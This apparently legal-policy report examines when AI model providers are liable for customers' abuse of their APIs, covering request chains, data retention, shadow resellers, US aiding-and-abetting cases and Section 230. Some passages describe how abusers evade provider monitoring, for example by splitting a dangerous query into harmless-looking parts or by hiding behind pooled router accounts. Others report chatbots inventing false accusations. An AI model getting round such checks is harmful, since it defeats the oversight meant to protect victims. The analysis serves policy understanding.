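# What internet intermediary liability implies for AI model providers whose APIs are abused

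## How access to AI models is sold, and when a supplier answers for a customer's wrong

Intermediary liability law determines when a business must answer for what other people do with its service. An intermediary is any business whose service carries, stores or enables what others do or say. For example, a web host stores its customers' pages, an email service delivers their messages, and a bank moves their money. Around the turn of the century, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union gave internet intermediaries special protection from this liability. Chaudhry recounts in *AI and digital governance* that they wanted to help the online economy grow and protect free speech, and hoped intermediaries would deal with illegal material themselves. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor, and it often comes with conditions, such as a duty to act on complaints.

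Companies that sell access to AI models now face the same question. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs a model on its own or rented servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Some people use the model to write malware, run scams or make sexual images of real people. Their victims may then try to hold the provider responsible, since it usually has more money than the culprit and is much easier to find. What the law can sensibly require of a provider depends on what the provider can know and do, which depends on how a request gets from the user to the model.

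### One request, from end user to model and back

Suppose a small company sells a tutoring app built on a provider's model. The company is a downstream developer, meaning a customer that builds a service on the API and has users of its own. (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for those who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model.) When a student types a question, the app sends it to the company's server. The server adds standing instructions for the model, attaches an API key, which is a secret code that identifies the account to charge, and sends the request to the provider. The provider checks the key, runs the model and returns an answer to the company's server, which relays it to the student.

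The student sees only the app, and usually cannot tell which model wrote the answer or what instructions accompanied the question. The developer knows the most about the student, including the login, payment details and history of use. It can log every question and answer, filter either one, and close the student's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to associate every upload with a user, so that a report of abuse can be traced to that user.

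The provider's servers process the full text of the question and the answer, but the provider cannot see the student. Requests from ten thousand students arrive under one company's account and look much alike. A developer can fix part of this by attaching a safety identifier, a scrambled version of a username or email address that stays the same from one request to the next. The provider can then tell that one person sent forty suspicious requests, though not who that person is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Some middlemen support them too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how developers can send them through its gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

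A provider may not store everything it processes. By default, OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose "Zero Data Retention", which keeps their content out of those logs, and in exchange they take responsibility for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Under every setting, OpenAI still scans incoming images for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and holds suspected images for human review.

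A provider that retains no customer data may miss some abuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone. Someone could get past such a check by splitting a dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones. In August 2026 OpenAI was still testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. At that time, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had imposed 30 days' retention on business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then moved to soften the rule by letting these customers hold the data on their own servers.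 How much abuse a provider can see is therefore partly a commercial decision, and competition for privacy-minded customers pushes it toward seeing less.

What a provider can stop follows from what it can tell apart. The escalating steps in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which cover GPT-5 and later models, work roughly like this:

- OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and drop the request if it fails them.
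- When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the safety identifier from its models. It currently has no way to unblock one.
- If an organization's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the whole organization's access to the model.

The blocks on individual users currently target suspicious biology and chemistry, so they cover a small part of what people might do wrong. Without identifiers, the provider can respond to one student's repeated abuse only by tolerating it or by cutting off the tutoring company and everyone who uses it. A blocked student can also evade the block by opening a new account with the app, which only the developer can prevent.

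### Four kinds of abuse

The simplest case is abuse by the account holder. The provider has a contract with the wrongdoer and probably their payment card details, and closing the account penalizes that person.

Abuse by a downstream developer's users is a harder case, for the reasons the tutoring app illustrates. The developer may be innocent, careless, or aware of the abuse and glad of the revenue. The provider may not be able to tell which for a while, and the best evidence is often how the developer responds to a warning.

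When an API key is stolen, the account holder is also a victim. A key works like a password, so anyone who holds it can spend on the account. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on keys leaking through mobile traffic and a flaw in LiteLLM, a relay program, that could expose the keys it manages. Checking customers' identities does little here, because the provider checked the account holder, not the thief. A sudden change in the volume, location or subject matter of requests is a better sign of theft. The standard example is Microsoft's dispute with people who used stolen keys to its Azure AI service, which is a case of a provider's own enforcement.

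The last kind runs through a reseller that hides its customers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the routers used for this, which honest businesses use as well. A router issues its own credentials to its customers. When a request comes in, the router picks one of several accounts it holds with the provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The router can read the whole exchange, while the provider sees a pooled account. Because routers spread traffic across the pool, one person's requests may reach the provider under several accounts, and a pattern that would stand out under one key can go unnoticed.

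Many routing services are open about what they do. OpenRouter, a well-known routing company, carried about 2% of the world's monthly language-model tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in May 2026, according to an estimate in *KeyPooling* (2026), a technical study of these services. The problem is sellers that disclose neither their source nor their identity. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "shadow APIs". They sell access on their own credentials, do not document where it comes from, and serve regions that the official provider excludes. The study searched published papers' code and found 17 such services behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17. Official terms forbid reselling keys, so this trade breaches contract. A sample drawn from researchers' code is weak evidence of how many criminals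 buy the same way, but it does show that the channel is easy to find and that respectable people use it.

Resellers also make it harder to prove which model produced an output. A relay can change the instructions, swap in another model or edit the answer. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays, four returned tool calls (requests for the customer's software to perform some action) even though the researchers had switched tools off. Zhang and colleagues ran identity tests on 24 shadow endpoints, and 11 did not match the advertised model. A victim who holds a harmful output with a provider's name on it therefore cannot be sure that the provider's model produced it. The provider's logs, if it kept any, might settle the question.

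Two related problems fall outside the subject. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own machine, so no provider handles the requests or can refuse them. And when a model does harm that no customer wanted, there is no customer's wrong for the provider to answer for. Such harm becomes more likely with the AI agents that *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as acting under only limited human oversight.

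### Whose wrong, and whose fault

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrongful act, while secondary liability is responsibility for helping, or failing to stop, someone else's. If a fraudster uses a model to write letters to pensioners, the fraudster is directly liable for the fraud, and the obvious claim against the provider is a secondary one. But because the model composed the letters, a victim could also argue that the provider itself did something wrongful, an argument that web hosts rarely face.

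A separate distinction is whether liability requires fault. Under negligence, a defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm, so the victim has to show what a careful company would have done differently. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. In the stolen key example, if a clever thief evaded the provider's sensible theft detection, the provider should win a negligence case but would lose a strict liability one. Strict liability gives the provider a reason to invent precautions no court would have thought to demand, and to drop any customer whose lawful business brings in less than the liability it risks. Dropping such customers is a form of over-removal, which means blocking lawful material or innocent customers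 to avoid liability.

The two distinctions divide claims differently. A negligence claim against a provider is usually a direct claim about the provider's own carelessness, even though a criminal did the immediate damage. Courts are often reluctant to make one party guard against another's crimes, but a negligence claim does not require the provider to have wanted any harm. Aiding and abetting, the form of secondary liability in the two leading Supreme Court cases, requires much more than carelessness.

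### The US test for aiding and abetting

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that their algorithms recommended ISIS content to likely sympathizers, and that the companies removed too little of that content. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

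The Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch*, an older appeals court decision that Congress had named in the statute. A plaintiff must establish three things:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of its role in an overall illegal or wrongful activity when it helped.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the principal wrong.

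Six factors bear on whether help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, its relation to the wrongdoer, its state of mind, and how long the help lasted. All six are meant to identify conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the Court warned against treating them as a checklist. The weaker the proof of knowledge, the stronger the proof of assistance must be, and vice versa.

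The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The family had adequately alleged a wrongful act and general awareness, but not knowing and substantial assistance. ISIS had used services open to everybody on the same terms, and the complaint did not allege that it had planned the nightclub attack on them. The algorithms matched ISIS videos to interested viewers just as they matched any other content. That left the companies' failure to do enough, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance", and the family could point to no legal duty to cut off customers after discovering their illicit use. The justices also worried that if knowing about bad users and failing to stop them were enough, any communications provider would be liable for nearly any wrong committed over its network.

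Two years later the same reasoning protected gun makers. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers, mostly for negligence, over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most suits against gun companies over criminals' misuse of guns, but it has an exception for companies that knowingly break gun-sale laws. To use that exception, Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by retail dealers. It alleged that they supplied dealers they knew were crooked, declined to police their distribution chains, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels.

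In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the manufacturers won, again unanimously. An accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or tied any manufacturer to a particular illegal sale. It also had not addressed the fact that manufacturers sell to distributors, who then sell to the dealers accused of wrongdoing. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more about it, but it called this indifference and held that indifference is not assistance. Military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names also appeal to lawful buyers, so Mexico's claims about their marketing added little.

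A supplier could still lose under either opinion if it acted like the one in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). A mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this doctor was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times that rate by weight. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and kept selling to him after the Bureau of Narcotics warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

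Critics question the distinction between a pharmacy that acts and a gun maker that merely fails to act. *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, borrows the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian, which can be described as either driving into somebody or failing to brake. A company with a long record of routine sales can present a sale to a crooked customer as a continuation of its usual business, and so as inaction, while an individual with no such record would seem to be doing something new.

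That criticism is especially strong for model providers. Under the two rulings, a provider does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some fraction of its customers run scams, or by skipping a precaution that would have caught them. But a gun maker's part ends when the gun leaves the factory, whereas a provider's servers carry out every request, so a provider that fails to close an account is also continuing to answer its requests. The platforms in *Taamneh* also did little or no screening before users posted, while a provider that sorts requests by risk and emails warnings builds up a record of what it knew about a particular account and when. If it acts on what it finds, it is clearly not trying to help the crime succeed, but if it keeps billing the account, it looks more like the pharmacy than a provider that never checked does. The law would then give providers an undesirable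 incentive not to check.

A hidden reseller helps the provider's defense because it puts an independent middleman between the provider and the criminal, like the distributors in Mexico's case. Copyright has its own doctrines of secondary liability, at issue in *Cox v. Sony*. The terrorism and gun cases did not settle what a model provider owes in negligence. Mexico's reasonable-care theory was subject to a statute written for the gun industry, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Whether a company could have taken some cheap measure to reduce its users' crimes may be most of the argument in a negligence case, though it matters little to aiding and abetting.

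### How a model provider differs from a host, an email service and a bank

Courts and lawmakers will reach for older intermediaries as analogies. Five facts determine how well each one fits.

| | Web host | Email service | Bank | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the harmful thing? | The customer | The sender | The criminal; the bank moves the money | The model, at a user's request |
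| Does the provider see it? | It can inspect stored files, but often learns from complaints | Filters scan passing mail, unless the sender encrypts it | It sees parties and amounts, seldom the real purpose | It processes every request and reply, but may keep neither |
| Does anything remain to be removed? | Yes, the page stays up | Rarely, since the recipient has a copy | Sometimes, if money is still in the account | Usually nothing within the provider's reach |
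| Can it identify the customer? | Partly, from payment and contact details | Poorly, for free accounts | Usually, because the law requires checks | The account holder in part; end users seldom |
| How easily can the customer go elsewhere? | Easily, after some work to move the site | Very easily | With more difficulty | Often with a small software change, though the best models have few sellers |

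The provider's position is weakest on the question of who makes the harmful content. A host doesn't write the phishing page on its servers, whereas a provider's model may have written all of it. The user still matters, since a model produces little until somebody asks, and Chaudhry notes that user and system depend on each other, to an extent, for the result. The user's share ranges from nearly everything, when they paste in a finished threat and ask for a translation, to very little, when they type "write something that will frighten her".

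The provider can see more than any of the others at the moment of the request, but may see less than they do a minute later. It also lacks context. A request to write a polite email from a company's finance director looks innocent whether it comes from the director or a thief impersonating her. Banks have the same difficulty with payments and respond by looking at patterns over time, which requires keeping records.

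Model providers differ from hosts most in what they can remove. Notice-and-takedown requires an intermediary to act on reported material, either to keep its protection or to meet a duty, and assumes that the intermediary still stores the material. Once a model provider has sent an answer to the customer, deleting its own log does nothing for the victim. The provider can still learn about an account from a complaint, but the remedy has to concern future requests. The exception is a company that also publishes the images it generates on its own platform, because it has a host's powers as well.

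How well a provider can identify an abuser depends heavily on the kind of abuse. It can learn a good deal about an account holder if it asks. It learns only what a developer passes on about the developer's users, and almost nothing about a shadow reseller's customers. When someone uses a stolen key, the provider has the name of the key's owner instead of the thief's.

Xie and colleagues observe that software connected through a router can switch providers by changing only the address to which it sends requests. A fraudster who needs fluent emails has many suppliers, so a ban will delay them by perhaps an afternoon. Someone who needs the most capable model available has only a few, and refusal by all of them would be a serious obstacle. A duty to cut off abusers therefore improves safety more where the harm depends on scarce capabilities than where any competent model will do.

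## Section 230 and whether a model's output is someone else's content

When someone sues an American internet company over a user's post, the company usually raises Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act before it argues about negligence or aiding and abetting. If this 1996 law applies, the claim fails however careless the company was. Web hosts and social networks have relied on it for decades, and model providers would like the same protection. But Section 230 covers only content that someone else provided, and a model's answer does not exist until the provider's servers produce it.

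### The three elements and the exceptions

Section 230(c)(1) stops courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, divided this into three elements:

1. The defendant provides an interactive computer service.
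2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some content.
3. Someone other than the defendant created that content.

Model providers should easily meet the definition of an interactive computer service, which includes systems that let many users reach a server. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that the definition almost certainly includes models offered through an API. Some claims about a company's own product design can proceed because they do not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving.

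It is much harder to determine whether a model's output is someone else's content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Content can therefore have several providers, and a company that helped create it cannot use the defense just because a user helped too.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors can charge a company that knowingly takes part in a customer's fraud. Courts have mostly limited this exception to prosecutions, which means victims generally can't use it in their own suits. Another exception preserves intellectual property law, so copyright owners can sue as if Section 230 did not exist. Courts disagree about which other rights this exception covers. The Ninth Circuit limits it to established federal rights such as copyrights, patents and trademarks.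 The Third Circuit has also applied it to a state-law right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name and face. If someone's face appears in a fake advertisement, whether the company can use Section 230 as a defense may depend on which court hears the case. Narrower exceptions cover communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims.

Unlike a conditional safe harbor, Section 230 still applies when a company ignores a victim's complaint. The test is who made the content, and learning about a post does not make a company its author. The Fourth Circuit adopted this reading early, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user had advertised tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and Zeran said AOL was slow to remove the posts after he complained. The court ruled for AOL, partly because liability on notice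 would give companies a reason to delete whatever anyone complained about.

### Material contribution

Most websites sort, format or recommend what their users write, and a broad reading of "development" would cover all of that. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a company develops content only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site made users answer questions about characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation from drop-down menus, and housing law restricts choosing tenants on such grounds. The site lost its protection for the menus because it had required the allegedly unlawful content, but kept it for an "additional comments" box where users could write whatever they liked.

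Later decisions applied the test generously to websites. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit distinguished displaying content from being responsible for what makes it illegal, and protected a review site that had turned users' ratings into stars. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a mother sued a website whose features had helped her son find the drugs that killed him. The court ruled against her, calling the features neutral tools for other people's communication.

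Courts agree less about recommendation algorithms. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a feed recommending a dangerous video to a child could fall outside Section 230. A New York appeals court rejected that approach the following year, as Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) recounts. But TikTok's feed only chose among videos that other people had made, while a language model also composes the text.

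### The argument from the user's prompt

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the fullest case for covering model output in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argues that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and that the prompt box is as blank as the comments box in *Roommates*. She adds that OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests and has built guardrails against many of them. If a user asks for an invoice that appears to come from a real company's accounts department, then on this view everything that makes the invoice illegal came from the user, who chose the fraud and the victim. The model supplied fluent wording, which it would also supply for a genuine invoice.

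Miers also relied on cases about search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google's automatic snippets because they came entirely from other people's web pages, and another court extended the defense to suggested search terms. Miers argued that a chatbot similarly rearranges third-party text from its training data. Replying to a reader under the article, she conceded that this argument was weaker than her argument about the user's role in creating the content.

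By the end of that year the claim had become more tentative. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023), in *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, suggested that "perhaps" providers could use Section 230 to the extent that outputs derive entirely from what third parties supplied. They put more weight on policy, arguing that providers need protection from oppressive litigation to keep improving their models. Miers had earlier warned that without immunity a plaintiff could deliberately prompt a model to produce something unlawful and then sue over it, and that small developers could not afford such suits. These are good reasons for a legislature to limit liability, but weaker reasons to believe that the 1996 statute already does so. Unconditional immunity would also protect providers that never improve their models.

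Miers has since abandoned the statutory argument. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (January 2026) quotes her, by then a law professor at the University of Akron. She now considers providers at least partial creators of what their models write, which puts them outside Section 230, and she favors a new immunity designed for output with mixed authorship. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards.

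### Why the text of the statute favors victims

The biggest obstacle for providers is the phrase "in whole or in part". A user can be the main author of a fraud while the model still generates some of the words. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, predicted in Lawfare that courts would probably treat the companies deploying these models as content providers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks so too. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or analyzing other people's content, and so lose protection. These opinions don't bind courts, but they come from people with quite different politics and interests.

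Search snippets are also a poor comparison. A snippet copies someone else's words, so the victim can usually look for the author, but a model can produce an accusation that nobody made. Henderson and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false statement that one of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. If Section 230 covered that statement, Lemley would have no one to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh raised this objection in 2023.

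Providers have a stronger Section 230 defense when a user deliberately abuses a model than when the model invents facts, because deliberate abuse always involves a guilty user. How much stronger depends on the request. Henderson and colleagues place models on a spectrum between a search engine, which retrieves content, and a "creative engine", which generates it. A system that only quotes its sources has a good claim to the defense, and a model that reuses material from the user's prompt has a weaker one. A provider can argue that a threat was the user's if the model only translated it, but can hardly argue this if the model chose what to threaten.

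### Forrest, Bouck and Suddeth

The closest rulings so far concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta gives advertisers AI tools for improving their ads. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers had used a well-known businessman's identity to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished ads looked like and automatically adjusted them to attract viewers. The federal trial court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case because the parties disputed the facts about how far Meta had shaped the ads.

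*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, went further. Scammers had bought cheap shares in a Chinese education company, promoted them to drive up the price and then sold, leaving other investors with nearly worthless stock. Their Facebook and Instagram ads led to WhatsApp groups where people posing as experts recommended the shares. According to the complaint, at least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a respected analyst at Bank of America. The investors alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool called Advantage+ Creative, which generates new text and images from an advertiser's material.

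In an order reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Chief Judge Richard Seeborg describes a Reuters journalist's test of Meta's AI ad tool. The journalist asked for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added an invitation to earn "steady weekly income with our proven system", which the journalist had not written. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but he held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". Tushnet (2026) notes in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Seeborg distinguished structuring the information that users provide, which Section 230 allows, from creating the information itself.

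This reasoning almost directly contradicts the argument that a model's output is the user's content because the user wrote the prompt. If a few embellishments can make Meta a co-creator of an ad, a provider whose model writes the whole ad from a one-line request has a weaker claim to immunity. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests reading the decision to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover newly generated material but may still cover verbatim copies of a user's text or of indexed pages.

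On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026), a similar suit by financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. One fake ad used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, and attributed invented words to him. The plaintiffs argued that Meta helped develop the ads by showing them to the people most likely to respond. But they did not allege that Meta helped create the ads, and in their complaint they described the scammers uploading finished material. Seeborg therefore treated Meta's targeting as a neutral tool, as in *Dyroff*.

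Notice did not help the Suddeth plaintiffs either. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claim that Meta had failed to combat "known scams", because they had not alleged that Meta knew of a conspiracy operating independently of Meta's role as a publisher. Their contract claim failed because Meta's terms prohibited advertisers from posting scams but did not promise users that Meta would do anything specific about them.

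The two cases involved the same company's advertising system, but their Section 230 outcomes differed because the plaintiffs alleged different things. Later plaintiffs will presumably allege that AI wrote the text whenever they plausibly can.

Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case anyway in June 2026, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements in securities trading. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the Act. Another judge followed the ruling in two related cases in July. The Act would not bar a claim by someone who paid a fake invoice or sent money to an invented lover, because neither involves trading in securities. Even so, *Bouck* shows that a victim who defeats Section 230 may gain little, since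 the rest of the case still has to succeed.

### What these rulings decided, and what courts have said about model providers

A judge rules on a motion to dismiss before anyone has produced evidence, assuming that the alleged facts are true and deciding whether they could plausibly support a claim. Section 230 is an affirmative defense, so the company has to show that it applies, and a plaintiff can survive the motion by alleging facts that might defeat the defense. Neither *Bouck* nor *Suddeth* therefore decided whether Meta's tool wrote the particular ads that deceived the investors, and Seeborg gave the *Suddeth* plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. As the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, *Bouck* does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

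Losing such a motion is still expensive, and it became more so in August 2026. Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit to review a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230 to lawsuits over social media addiction. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not confer immunity from being sued, so Meta could not appeal until the cases ended. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the law is useful mostly because it allows early dismissal, since a website that faces years of litigation will often delete a post instead. The digital-rights group EFF made a similar prediction. For a model provider, the equivalent would be refusing more prompts or dropping more customers, including innocent ones.

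No ruling has yet settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the treatment of generative AI features an issue of first impression in August. Courts have instead decided cases about model providers on other grounds:

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal court let claims over a teenager's death proceed. It found that the makers of a companion chatbot plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable, and it put off any defense based on treating them as publishers.
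- In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law, because its warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact and because it had not been negligent.
- In July 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported, Google failed to get a defamation case over its AI's statements dismissed. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the activist's theory for proving actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the risk.

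A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to deliberate abuse. In that case, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The suits against xAI over sexual images made with its Grok model may also produce a ruling. A Munich court has treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content, though under German law, Techdirt reports.

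The pattern suggests that providers shouldn't count on Section 230, but that losing its protection may not ruin them. OpenAI won *Walters* without it. The Supreme Court's demanding test for aiding and abetting would still apply, and Henderson and colleagues expect it to exclude liability in all but the most extreme AI cases.

### Does the law reward providers for doing less safety work?

Henderson and colleagues argue that training a model to give safer answers might weaken a company's Section 230 defense. A company whose system copies passages from other people's websites could keep the defense even if some of the passages encourage suicide. If the company then trains the system to write safer answers in its own words, the company becomes a creator and may be liable whenever the training fails. A company that pays contractors to write model answers also looks more like a speaker than one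 that relies on ratings volunteered by users, although malicious users can corrupt those ratings.

Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove a legal incentive for companies to stop reviewing the content on their services. In the early 1990s, a court declined to hold CompuServe liable for material on its service that it had not reviewed. Another court then treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher because it moderated its message boards.

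The argument is persuasive for AI search, where a product that only quotes its sources is a realistic alternative, but much less so for a general-purpose model sold through an API. Henderson and colleagues themselves conclude that a raw model with no safety training is already unlikely to qualify for Section 230 protection in many cases, because it generates new text. A provider that gave up safety training would therefore gain little or no protection. To regain the defense, it would have to stop selling a model that generates new text, which is what its customers pay for.

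Under the material contribution test, some safety measures also carry less legal risk than others. Refusing a request adds nothing unlawful. A filter that stops nine scam letters and misses the tenth does not make the tenth more fraudulent, though the model that wrote it may have. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the Northern California court held that a platform did not lose its protection by moderating posts with AI. Rewriting a user's text to soften it is riskier because the company supplies some of the words itself.

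Henderson and colleagues propose a remedy based on Section 230(c)(2), a separate provision that protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. They want courts to read it so that trying to remove false speech does not make a company liable if it otherwise would not be. The rule is sensible and modest, since it would not excuse everything a model writes. They admit that courts might refuse to extend it to a model whose messages the company had crafted by hand.

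The rules about knowledge, which apply once Section 230 no longer protects a provider, are a bigger threat to safety work. In *Bouck*, Seeborg found the ads so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent if they had passed its review process. Meta replied that the review was largely automated, but this didn't persuade him, since Meta had chosen to let software do it. Goldman criticizes him for hardly examining when a machine "knows" something, a question that matters to model providers because their software processes every prompt. On Seeborg's reasoning, if an automated check flags a request, or should have flagged it, that might count as the company's own knowledge of a crime.

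But abandoning the review would not have protected Meta, because Seeborg thought the company might also have acquired knowledge earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and fantastic profits. In *Walters*, OpenAI's extensive work on reducing false statements helped show that it was not negligent. These cases give a provider more reason to do safety work than to avoid it, though they also give it a reason to act quickly on what it finds.

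### The provider and the downstream developer

Suppose a developer runs a website that uses a provider's model to write product listings. A user asks for a listing for a fake cancer cure, the site publishes it, and a buyer who relies on it is harmed.

The developer has a better Section 230 argument than the model provider, even though the developer published the listing, because it can say that the user and the provider created the text. Henderson and colleagues similarly think that companies hosting other people's models likely have the defense even where the model's creator does not. This result is uncomfortable because the developer knows more about the user and can delete the listing, while the provider may never learn that anyone posted it.

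The developer can lose that advantage through its standing instructions to the model. An instruction to keep listings under 100 words is neutral, but one to promise dramatic medical results resembles the menus in *Roommates* because it helps produce the unlawful part. Most real instructions will fall between these. A developer that tells the model to be "as persuasive as possible" could argue that the instruction is neutral, but could not be confident of winning.

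The user and the developer both contributed to the output, but that isn't enough to protect the provider if its model wrote the false claims. The provider might also argue that it published nothing and merely returned text to a customer. That could defeat some claims on their merits, but it doesn't help with Section 230, which only bars claims that treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. It may not help much in defamation either, because Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak think that sending a false statement to a single outside user is probably publication. The provider's case is strongest when the customer supplied the unlawful material and the model only translated, shortened or corrected it.

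Section 230 prevented the Suddeth plaintiffs from relying on Meta's failure to stop known scams, because other people had written the ads. If a model wrote the ads, Section 230 probably would not protect the model's provider, and a victim could use an ignored warning against the provider.

Resellers may have the strongest defense in the chain. A reseller that forwards prompts and answers unchanged creates no content, so it looks much like the passive intermediary Congress had in mind in 1996, even if it hides its customers from the provider. If it rewrites the answers, as some do, it too becomes a partial creator.

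## Copyright notices, repeat infringers and the Cox v. Sony ruling

Section 230 does not protect internet companies from copyright claims over their users' copying, so Congress created a separate protection in 1998, in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Unlike Section 230, it is conditional. A web host keeps its protection only if it removes material when a copyright owner sends a proper complaint. Other countries have copied the procedure, and companies use it as a template for complaints about trademarks and abusive speech, as Urban, Karaganis and Schofield report in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). It is also a natural starting point for a model provider's complaints procedure, although a model provider usually has nothing to take down.

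### What Section 512 requires

The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects four kinds of service:

- carrying data across a network, as an internet access provider does
- caching, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery
- hosting material that users choose to store
- linking to material, as a search engine does

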